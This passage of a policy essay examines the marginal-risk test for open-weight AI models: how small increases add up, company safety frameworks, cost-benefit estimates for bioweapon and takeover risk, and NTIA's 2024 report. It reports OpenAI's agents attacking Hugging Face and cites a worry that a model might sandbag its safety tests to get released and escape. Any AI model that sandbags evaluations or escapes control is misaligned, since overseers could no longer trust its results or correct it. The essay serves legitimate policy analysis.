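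A tolerance set as a percentage of the existing risk allows larger increases as the risk grows. If each release may raise the risk by a tenth, the first can add 0.2 percentage points to the original 2%, and the twelfth can add almost 0.6. Together, the twelve releases can more than triple the original risk.

Small steps are also hard to detect. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, from 2% to 3%, and about 18,000 per group for the last, from 13% to 14%. Detecting the whole increase, from 2% to 14%, would take fewer than 80 per group. A regulator who tests each model only against its predecessor could get twelve inconclusive trials, and if critics have the burden of proof, all twelve models would pass. One modest trial against the fixed baseline would detect the full increase, provided researchers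 could still keep the comparison group from using AI.

### When the number of releases matters

Defenders of the test can object that misuse doesn't accumulate like this. Someone planning an attack needs only one good model, so the risk should depend on the best model available, not on the number of models. The table shows six releases under that assumption, again starting from 2%.

| Release | Novice's chance with this model | Chance with the best model so far | Points added |
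|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Second | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Third | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Fourth | 3% | 4% | 0 |
| Fifth | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Sixth | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A critic who compared each model with the original 2% and added up the differences would get 11 points, but the chance has risen by only 3. The objection is a good one against anybody who counts releases, but it doesn't apply to the twelve releases above. Each of those was a point better than the last, so the best available model improved by 12 points. Increases measured from a moving baseline always add up to the whole rise, because each starts where the previous one ended.

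A copy of an open model adds no risk only if the three conditions from Williams and colleagues hold: awareness, easy switching and no gain from combining models. They were writing about companies that lower their safeguards to match a rival's, but the conditions apply equally here.

An equally capable second model can still add risk by reaching novices who haven't heard of the first. Suppose an open model raises a novice's chance from 2% to 8%, but only 40% of novices have heard of it. Their average chance is then 4.4%. If a second model reaches 40% of novices independently of the first, 64% will know about at least one, and the average rises to about 5.8%. A third such model brings it to about 6.7%. The second model adds about 1.4 points and the third about 0.9, so each copy adds less risk than the one before.

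Williams and colleagues think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one may take more effort because the user has to find enough computing power and get the model to work with other software. An open model that runs on a laptop can therefore add risk even if an equally capable one that needs a data centre already exists.

Combining models can increase risk by more than the sum of their separate increases. In a hypothetical two-stage attack, one model gives a novice a 50% chance of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, while another model does the reverse. Either model alone gives the novice a 5% chance of completing both stages. Using each model for the stage it handles better raises that chance to 25%. OpenAI found that no single open model consistently beat the others on biology tests, which suggests that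 attackers might gain something from combining them, although test scores can't show how much.

Accidents follow a different pattern, because they depend on how many people use a faulty model. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and what people have called "AI psychosis". If one user in a million comes to serious harm each year, a model with 50 million users harms 50 people a year. A second model with the same fault harms 30 more if it attracts 30 million people who weren't using such a model before, and no one else if all its users switched from the first. A release can therefore add to the harm by increasing total exposure, even if it is no more capable than existing models.

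Each risky model is another chance to lose control of an AI system. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the risks add up almost in full, as they did for the two careless laboratories, and twelve models bring the total to about 11.4%. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would raise the total further, but this is speculation. The total could also be lower, because developers use similar methods. If all twelve models are safe or unsafe for the same reason, the later eleven add little to the risk from the first.

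### Whether defences keep up

Another reply is that defences improve between releases. Software owners fix flaws, platforms improve their filters, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screen more of their orders. If these defences remove risk as fast as new models add it, n × d is a bad forecast.

How much small increases add up depends on how fast new releases add risk and how fast defences remove it. Suppose new releases add 4 points of risk each year, and better defences then remove a quarter of all the risk that AI has added so far. The total eventually levels off at 16 points before each year's improvements in defences and 12 points after them. To hold it at 5 points after the improvements, defences would have to remove about 44% a year.

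Nobody has good figures for these rates, and they surely differ by field. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, though some owners will take months to install it. Speeding up vaccine production takes years of investment. Even for software, the evidence is mixed. Heldt and colleagues tested models in five environments, and the models were better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them in only two.

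An assessor also has to decide which defences to credit to a release. If spam filters would have improved anyway, total risk falls with or without the new model, and the improvement isn't a reason to publish it. The assessor should credit the model only with defences that people couldn't have built without it, or would have built only later.

The choice of rule determines who benefits from better defences. If the limit is measured from a fixed baseline, a defence that removes 2 points of risk makes room for two more releases that add 1 point each. The government may have paid for that defence to make people safer, but the new releases would cancel the gain. A regulator could prevent this by lowering the limit whenever defences improve, but then developers who helped build the defences would get nothing in return. The regulator can't choose between these two policies using only data on how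 well defences work.

### Small shares of a large total

Each developer's marginal risk can be close to zero even when the total is enormous. Take again the three imaginary developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and nine times out of ten the result is fatal:

0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers the same calculation gives a risk of 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%, and with one it gives 72%. Each of the three can therefore truthfully claim that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Their three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. No developer's marginal risk includes the other 80 points. With ten developers the total is practically 90%, and each one's contribution falls to about one in 2.7 million.

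One could instead add the developers one at a time and average each one's contribution over every possible order. The first one added contributes 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, so each developer's average, which economists call the Shapley value, is 29.76. The three shares add up to the full 89.28, which is useful for assigning responsibility, but they don't predict what would happen if one developer stopped. The marginal figure does predict that, but it leaves most of the danger unassigned.

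In an example from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, each run by a different company and none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one company had taken precautions, the worker would still have been exposed at the other four mines and fallen ill, so each company's marginal contribution is exactly zero. The worker would have avoided the disease only if at least four of the five companies had taken precautions.

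Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and under that test none of the five companies would be liable. Some jurisdictions abandon the test when several parties contribute to the same harm, and hold each of them liable. Williams and colleagues suggest, without a full legal analysis, that AI companies could face similar claims if, for example, several models contributed to sexual images of one person made without that person's consent. They think a company would be especially exposed if it had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the risk.

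These rulings show that some legal systems hold a company responsible even when its own carelessness made no difference to the outcome. The marginal calculation was still correct, since one careful company wouldn't have saved the worker.

### Parfit and Quinn

Derek Parfit discussed cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five "mistakes in moral mathematics". In one case, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the electric current through every one of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, they cause the victims agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. By that standard, a developer could do wrong by publishing a copy of a dangerous model even if the copy added no risk.

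Applying this requires knowing which acts belong to the set. Parfit included the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If three developers publish equally dangerous models, the group is all three of them. A fourth developer, whose weak model no attacker would use, isn't in it. The asbestos case is harder because any four of the five companies could have prevented the disease, and Parfit's definition doesn't identify which four.

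The same chapter also offers some support for the test. In one case, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are needed to rescue them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. Someone who credits each rescuer with an equal share would tell you to stay, because your share would be 25 lives. Parfit thought this was plainly a mistake, since 110 people live if you go and only 100 if you stay. So it can be right to ask what difference your own act makes, given what others will do. More people survive when everyone in the rescue case reasons this way, but when all the torturers do, a thousand people are left in agony.

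Another mistake is to ignore very small chances of affecting very large numbers of people. The tenth developer's one in 2.7 million chance, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 2,900 expected deaths.

Parfit's example involves many torturers, but a series of small steps can also go wrong when one person makes every decision. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting gives him slightly more electric current than the one before, but he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down. Every step seems worth taking, since he gets the money for no noticeable increase in pain. Yet at the highest settings he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be back at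 zero.

This suggests that risk could accumulate even without competition between developers. A regulator that controlled every release and decided reasonably each time could still end up allowing a level of risk that it would have rejected outright at the start. Quinn's advice was to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look worthwhile when that point is reached. A risk limit is such a stopping point. The developer of the sixth model can fairly complain that it adds no more risk than the fifth, but a developer could make the same complaint wherever the limit was set.

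The comparison with open models is imperfect. Quinn's man can't feel a single step, while a release that adds 1 point adds real victims, whether or not a trial is large enough to detect them. A regulator who could measure each point accurately would add them up, so the puzzle fits best when the increases are too small for evaluators to detect. Open release is also worse than the device in that nobody can try out a world with twelve more open models and then return to this one. The man may try all the settings once a week before deciding whether to move up.

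### What company policies allow

Several AI companies have written comparisons with rivals into their rules. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The table shows what a rival's model can affect under each company's rules and the date of the wording.

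| Company | Date of wording | What a rival's model can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | whether the company goes ahead when the total risk from AI is high |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | how strong its safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | how well it protects a model's weights from theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | whether a model counts as reaching a risk threshold |
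| Microsoft | February 2025 | how much new capability a model counts as adding |
| Amazon | February 2025 | the same, if "existing tools" includes other models |

Anthropic's rule has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version introduced the broader exception for cases where rivals have weaker protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that exception alongside a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

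Anthropic's current rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

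If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high total risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must now publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is limited.

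These duties would make accumulation easier to notice, because someone would have to write down the total. But there is no figure at which the total becomes too high to continue. Anthropic also defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so deciding which risks are unavoidable determines much of the result before the analysis begins. One company can't stop the others, but if each treats the others' risks as unavoidable, every company's risk becomes part of another company's baseline.

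*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, the research centre where Williams and colleagues work, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI would rather Anthropic be candid about the limits of a commitment than make a promise it wouldn't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

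OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk won't "meaningfully" increase. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this exception, its safety advisory group considers the existing risk from other companies' dangerous models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

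OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites, which prevents a downward spiral but still allows a drop to just above that rival's level. The rule also doesn't quantify "meaningfully", so it in effect sets a tolerance of d per adjustment without specifying d. OpenAI could judge each of several adjustments insignificant without ever adding them up.

OpenAI may be about to change this. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The announcement didn't mention the exception for rivals. The framework was still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra* to rate a new model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

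Both companies also use fixed baselines, though for a different decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. On these questions, neither company can make its model look less dangerous by pointing to a competitor's latest release. They consider competitors afterwards, when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs or whether to go ahead.

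### How an open release can trigger these rules

Williams and colleagues say that a company that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker would have to establish that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk. The first two are hard to establish when the rival's model is closed. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, and a company under commercial pressure may be too ready to believe that its own are better than average.

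According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI acknowledged in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. That admission would be hard to reconcile with a claim to have rigorously confirmed that a closed rival's safeguards were weaker.

An open-weight release is much easier to assess, because anyone can download the model, test what it can do and check how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals. But the effect on total risk is just as uncertain and remains a matter of judgment, and the company making that judgment will be one that wants to relax its safeguards.

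Open releases affect protection against theft more directly, because a company gains little by guarding its weights closely if people can download an equally capable model for free. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows lower security when a model isn't meaningfully different from public models with weaker security, and published weights have no protection from copying. Williams and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies use comparisons with open models to justify weaker security measures, but that it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety measures.

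An open release could also affect Anthropic's commitments under its current policy. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, or when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. The term covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If another developer published the weights of such a model, Anthropic would no longer have the lead, and the other developer would struggle to show that it had contained the risk. Neither promise would then apply, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Open models currently trail the best closed ones, so this would probably happen only if developers changed what they choose to publish.

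Safeguards could weaken suddenly or gradually. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one developer's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time, and a slower process in which each company makes a small concession that nobody notices. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

Companies don't always take the opportunity. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, which it said came at great expense. But it was responding to an attack by its own agents and to evidence about its own model, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival published a dangerous model without safeguards.

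When companies do respond by loosening safeguards, the standard calculation misses part of the harm. Suppose all novices use closed services whose safeguards limit their chance of completing a harmful task to 4%. A developer then publishes an open model that gives them a 7% chance, and half of them switch to it. The average rises to 5.5%, an increase of 1.5 points. The closed companies then relax their safeguards until their users have a 6% chance, still below the open model's 7%. This raises the average to 6.5%, and the standard calculation leaves out that additional point.

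The open model's developer assumed that other companies' safeguards would stay the same, and reports a marginal risk of 1.5 points. The closed companies report zero because they assumed that anyone determined to do harm would already be using the open model. The actual increase is 2.5 points, so one point is missing from both assessments. To measure the full increase, a regulator would have to compare the risk before the release with the risk after everyone had responded to it.

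## Which harms and benefits are counted, and for whom

A regulator who could measure the full increase in risk would still have to decide which harms to include, whether to subtract any benefits, and whether it matters who gets hurt.

### What the 2024 framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps leave out the benefits of a release, the downsides of withholding it and unforeseen dangers. The steps also don't bring about the cooperation needed to address some harms, such as between developers of image models and the platforms where the images spread. In a footnote, they also set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which people permanently lose control of AI systems.

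Some of these omissions favour restriction and others favour release. In a hypothetical case, criminals would use a model to kill 10 people a year and clinics would use it to save 30. The model also has a one in 10 million chance each year of causing a takeover that kills all eight billion people, which comes to 800 expected deaths a year.

| What the assessor counts | Net expected deaths a year |
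|---|---|
| Known misuse only | 10 more |
| Known misuse and medical benefits | 20 fewer |
| Known misuse, medical benefits and takeover | 780 more |

An assessor who leaves out a model's benefits has reasons only to restrict it, while one who counts the benefits but ignores the risk of takeover has a reason to release it. Leaving out unknown risks also favours release, because it has the same effect as assuming they are zero. People often fail to foresee benefits too, and ignoring those makes restriction look better than it is. But leaving out benefits can also favour release, if readers who already value open models don't ask what a particular one is good for.

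### Measuring the benefits

Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, without open weights, communities in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits. The size of these benefits depends partly on what else the developer publishes. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers studying how a model picks up biases need its training data as well as its weights.

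There are few figures for the economic benefits of open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues called these benefits "largely undocumented", and *Beyond the Binary* found little specific research on them. It cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but that estimate covers software in general.

A working paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue gives a more direct estimate. Nagle (2025) introduces it to a general audience in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. MIT Sloan reports that they found open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Customers would save about $25 billion a year if they switched wherever it made sense, but most haven't switched, so this is a possible benefit. Part of the saving would be income that closed developers lost, and whether to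 count that loss depends on whose welfare the assessor includes.

The benefits of a release should be measured from the same baseline as its risks. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* defends the release of its Inkling models partly on the grounds that people could already download models at least as strong in dangerous fields. It also praises strong open models in general for spreading expertise beyond a few laboratories. But if earlier models make Inkling's added risk small, they may already provide much of that benefit. Inkling could still add a large benefit if, for example, it handled speech better than other open models.

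People also disagree about whether some effects are benefits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, contends that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. Anthropic replied in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that wide access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. In biology, it worries that someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years. Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, computing or software that open models make more useful, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

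*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a welfare model to put benefits and harms on one scale. The model combines the benefits and expected harms of each release policy over time, gives later years less weight, and includes a one-time penalty for open releases because nobody can recall the weights. The analyst has to supply the social value of a catastrophe. The discount rate also matters. At 3% a year, a death 30 years from now counts for about two fifths of a death today, which favours a release with immediate benefits and distant dangers.

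### An estimate in deaths and dollars

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 June 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attempted such a calculation for biological weapons. He considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make these weapons. He compared a world where these models were openly released with one where developers kept them closed behind good safeguards.

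Greenblatt guessed that the open models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for wider economic damage, which gives an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that loss, releasing the models openly would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering them only as closed services, and he doubted that it would.

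Greenblatt's stated figures don't quite lead to 100,000 deaths a year. He put COVID-19's toll at about 30 million and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or an average pandemic that kills 100 million. He did say the estimate was very uncertain, that some pandemics could be far worse than others, and that one attack might inspire more.

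Other researchers have used different probabilities and death tolls. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, considers AI that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. It concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion in damage. Another version, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. The first version's 0.85-point increase is much larger than Greenblatt's, but 12,000 expected deaths imply an average of only about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

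Estimates of the expected harm from AI-enabled epidemics depend heavily on the assumed death toll. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 appears to have done by April 2025. The increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean about 1,200 extra expected deaths a year if each such epidemic killed just over 100,000 people, or 360,000 if each killed 30 million.

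These forecasts don't isolate the effect of open weights. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and hard to trick, and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Screening could account for much of that reduction and would also help against open models. Greenblatt likewise thought good screening could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability, and that removing virology from an open model's training data might cut the model's risk by half or two thirds.

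Later evidence suggests that the capability Greenblatt assumed may have been further off than many experts thought. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to finish the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but only about 5% did. After the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though they expected it to reach 0.7% if newer models made novices five times as successful. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether the models of 2025 were dangerous in this way than of how many people would die if later models were.

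The table shows how the annual loss varies with the expected deaths and the value of a life.

| Expected deaths a year | At $1 million a life | At $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | $12 billion | $120 billion |
| 30,000 | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| 100,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

Nagle and Yue's $25 billion would outweigh only the smallest of these losses. A benefit of 2.2% of world GDP, roughly $2.2 trillion, would outweigh all of them. Greenblatt needed to know how much more people gain from a highly capable model when its weights are open than when it is available only as a service, and neither figure measures that. Without a good estimate of that difference, it is unclear whether the economic benefit would exceed the losses.

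The result also depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If would-be attackers could get half as much dangerous help from closed models as from open ones, keeping the weights closed might prevent 50,000 deaths rather than 100,000. The estimate also compares a world that has such open models with one that has none, so it doesn't apply to a single release. Once several were available, releasing another might add far fewer deaths.

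### How counting takeover reverses the result

Despite estimating such a heavy toll, Greenblatt concluded that the benefits of releasing these models probably outweighed it. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought open models would reduce it, because researchers outside the AI companies could study them freely and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Leaving takeover risk out of this calculation would favour restriction, the opposite of its effect in the imaginary clinic case.

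If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in 80,000 would prevent 100,000 expected deaths. Each year of open release would break even if it reduced the chance of takeover from 30% to 29.99875%. No study could detect such a small change, or show whether the releases had raised the chance instead. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models might raise it, for example by helping outside researchers build more powerful AI.

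Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether open models make takeover more or less likely. In the replies to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, one commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models. The commenter argued that researchers mostly used much smaller models, which would take longer to become dangerous, so developers could release those and keep the largest closed. Greenblatt answered that researchers would increasingly use somewhat bigger models, but he accepted a substantial chance that further open releases would make almost no difference to safety. Another commenter worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its safety tests, get released, and then spread out of control.

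Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for releasing such models, because the deaths would be a large and fairly direct harm, while the benefit was uncertain. But he thought that people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing them. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

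### The same total, different victims

Greenblatt's estimate is a total number of deaths, so it doesn't reflect how the risk is divided among people. Two hypothetical image models show why someone might care about that division. Criminals use both to blackmail people with faked sexual images, and we value the harm to each victim at $1 million. The first is a general model that exposes five million people to a small risk. The second is a version tuned on photographs of 100 particular people. Each model also gives five million users a benefit worth $50 a year.

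| | General model | Model tuned on 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 5 million | 100 |
| Yearly chance of becoming a victim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected victims | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss per exposed person | $10 | $500,000 |
| Total benefit minus total harm | $200 million | $200 million |

Someone who judges only by the sum of harms and benefits must treat the two releases alike and would allow both. They could tell them apart by counting other effects, such as the fear of being one of the 100, or how much easier it is to warn 100 people than five million. But if those effects cancelled out, it wouldn't matter to them that half of a small, known group would suffer for everyone else's convenience.

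On a rights-based view, each person has a claim against serious mistreatment that other people's small gains can't outweigh. People who hold this view would forbid the tuned model, however many users received $50, but they may disagree about the general model. If the five million users are also the people exposed, each can expect to gain $40, so it may be reasonable to ask them to accept the risk. But there will still be about 50 victims, each suffering as much as a victim of the tuned model. Stricter defenders of rights would therefore object to the general model too, even though nobody can name its victims in advance.

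This also helps explain why Kapoor and colleagues wanted to restrict tuned image models rather than the general models behind them. The general models have many other users, while models tuned on a particular victim may have no acceptable use. But the general models make the tuned ones possible. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that offenders favour open models for making sexual images of children because they can run them offline, with little chance that anyone will intervene. When an offender uses a photograph of a real child, that child is harmed and gets little or no benefit from the open model.

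### Consent and control

Neither the five million people nor the 100 have agreed to the risk. A person who downloads a model may accept its licence, but that doesn't bind the people they later blackmail. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, which would rule out most new roads and power stations as well as most AI models. Democracies usually let elected representatives decide which public risks to accept, with courts to protect individuals.

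Greenblatt thought a company would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive action" if it published a model with a reasonable chance of helping amateurs make biological weapons. He made an exception for decisions made by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed, representative citizens' assembly, in which ordinary members of the public study a question and vote on it. But a pandemic could reach everyone, including people outside the population the assembly was drawn from.

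Defenders of open weights reply that developers of closed models also impose decisions on people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, even though such models increasingly shape how people get information and communicate. With an open model, a hospital or a small language community can change the model's behaviour for itself. In its letter, Microsoft likewise warns against letting a few providers control critical technology.

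Open weights spread control over AI more widely, a benefit that is hard to express in deaths or dollars. But that control goes to whoever can run and modify the model, not to everyone it affects. A hospital that adapts a model can influence how it answers patients, but a teenager whose classmates use one to make fake images of her gains no control over it. Open models may also leave much of the existing concentration in the AI industry in place. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they will reduce it among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

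Some services give users part of this control without permanently releasing the weights. Thinking Machines, for example, lets customers train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. That protects bystanders better than publishing the weights would. But the company still decides what counts as misuse, and defenders of open weights want to take that power away from it.

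## Whether the test settled the dispute or moved it

People who disagree about baselines, burdens of proof and risk limits might still come to agree about open weights once they share a test. The test settled the dispute if former opponents now give the same answer for the same reasons, and moved it if they kept their verdicts and now argue about baselines, burdens or limits. They may also have put the test aside and argued about something else.

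The reasons matter because agreement on a verdict can be a coincidence. Suppose two officials want to block a Chinese open-weight model, one because it would help novices make a virus and the other because its developer copied an American product. If an American company released an equally capable model of its own, the official worried about the virus would still want to block it, and the one worried about copying wouldn't.

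In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues attributed much of the early disagreement to imprecise claims. If they were right, verdicts should have moved closer together once people specified the threat and the baseline for comparison.

### NTIA's decision to monitor

The US agency NTIA used the test within five months. The executive order on AI had called for a report to the President, and in that report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights. It had received 332 public comments. In the chapter on method, *Background*, NTIA reports that commenters generally agreed with judging open models by their marginal risks and benefits, and it quotes 17 comments as examples.

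The quoted commenters agreed on the term "marginal risk" more than on what open models should be compared with. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted to compare them with earlier technologies, and Meta wanted to compare them with closed models as well. CDT added a comparison with smaller AI models, which would be harder to control. Some commenters already drew policy conclusions. Databricks, a data company, thought the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks, even for the most capable ones. BSA, a software trade group, wanted governments to consider specific policies only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. Many of the 17 commenters publish, host or build on open models, so their agreement is weak evidence that opponents had changed their minds.

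NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than with search engines, other technologies or small AI models. It also had to go beyond the risk from open models already released. In the invented novice case, a new open model gave an 8% chance of success and the best existing one already gave 7%, so under NTIA's definition only the last percentage point would count towards a restriction.

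NTIA applied the same comparisons to benefits. It also warned that publishing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. But under its definition, an exact copy of an unsafe open model has a marginal risk of zero, so acting on the warning would require another standard.

The report also excluded many of the models used to cause the best-documented harm. NTIA covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, but noted that people use much smaller ones to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

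In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and recommended monitoring. A ban would have cut off evidence that the government needed for later decisions and might have driven investment abroad, while foreign developers could have kept publishing open weights. A hands-off policy would have left the government less able to understand the risks. NTIA called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly what future models would do.

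Monitoring helps most if the government learns of a danger before someone publishes the weights. NTIA therefore proposed testing closed models as an early warning and tracking the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match closed ones. Commenters' estimates ranged from about six months to a year and a half, and Meta thought nobody could give a general figure. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release, and that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

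NTIA wanted the government to consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, but it gave no ratio. If "substantially" means two to one, a model with marginal benefits of $10 billion could add $20 billion of harm before officials considered restricting it. An official who only compared the totals would consider restricting it at $10 billion. To choose between these rules, officials must judge whether it is worse to restrict a beneficial model or to allow a harmful one, and they can't settle that by doing more research on the model.

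An appendix illustrates how officials might decide what to restrict, based on how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help and how tightly the law controls the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could make it even though the materials were heavily regulated, the only option listed is to restrict models, both open and closed. If making it took a specialised doctorate and the supplier faced light regulation, the government would do nothing.

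NTIA offered this grid as a template and didn't propose thresholds. The grid doesn't account for the models people already have, so a copy of a dangerous model would fall in the same cell as the original. That makes it more like a capability threshold than a measure of marginal risk, although NTIA also wanted experts to consider how much additional help a model gave. These two standards could conflict, and in 2024 the agency also had a reason to postpone the decision.

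### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

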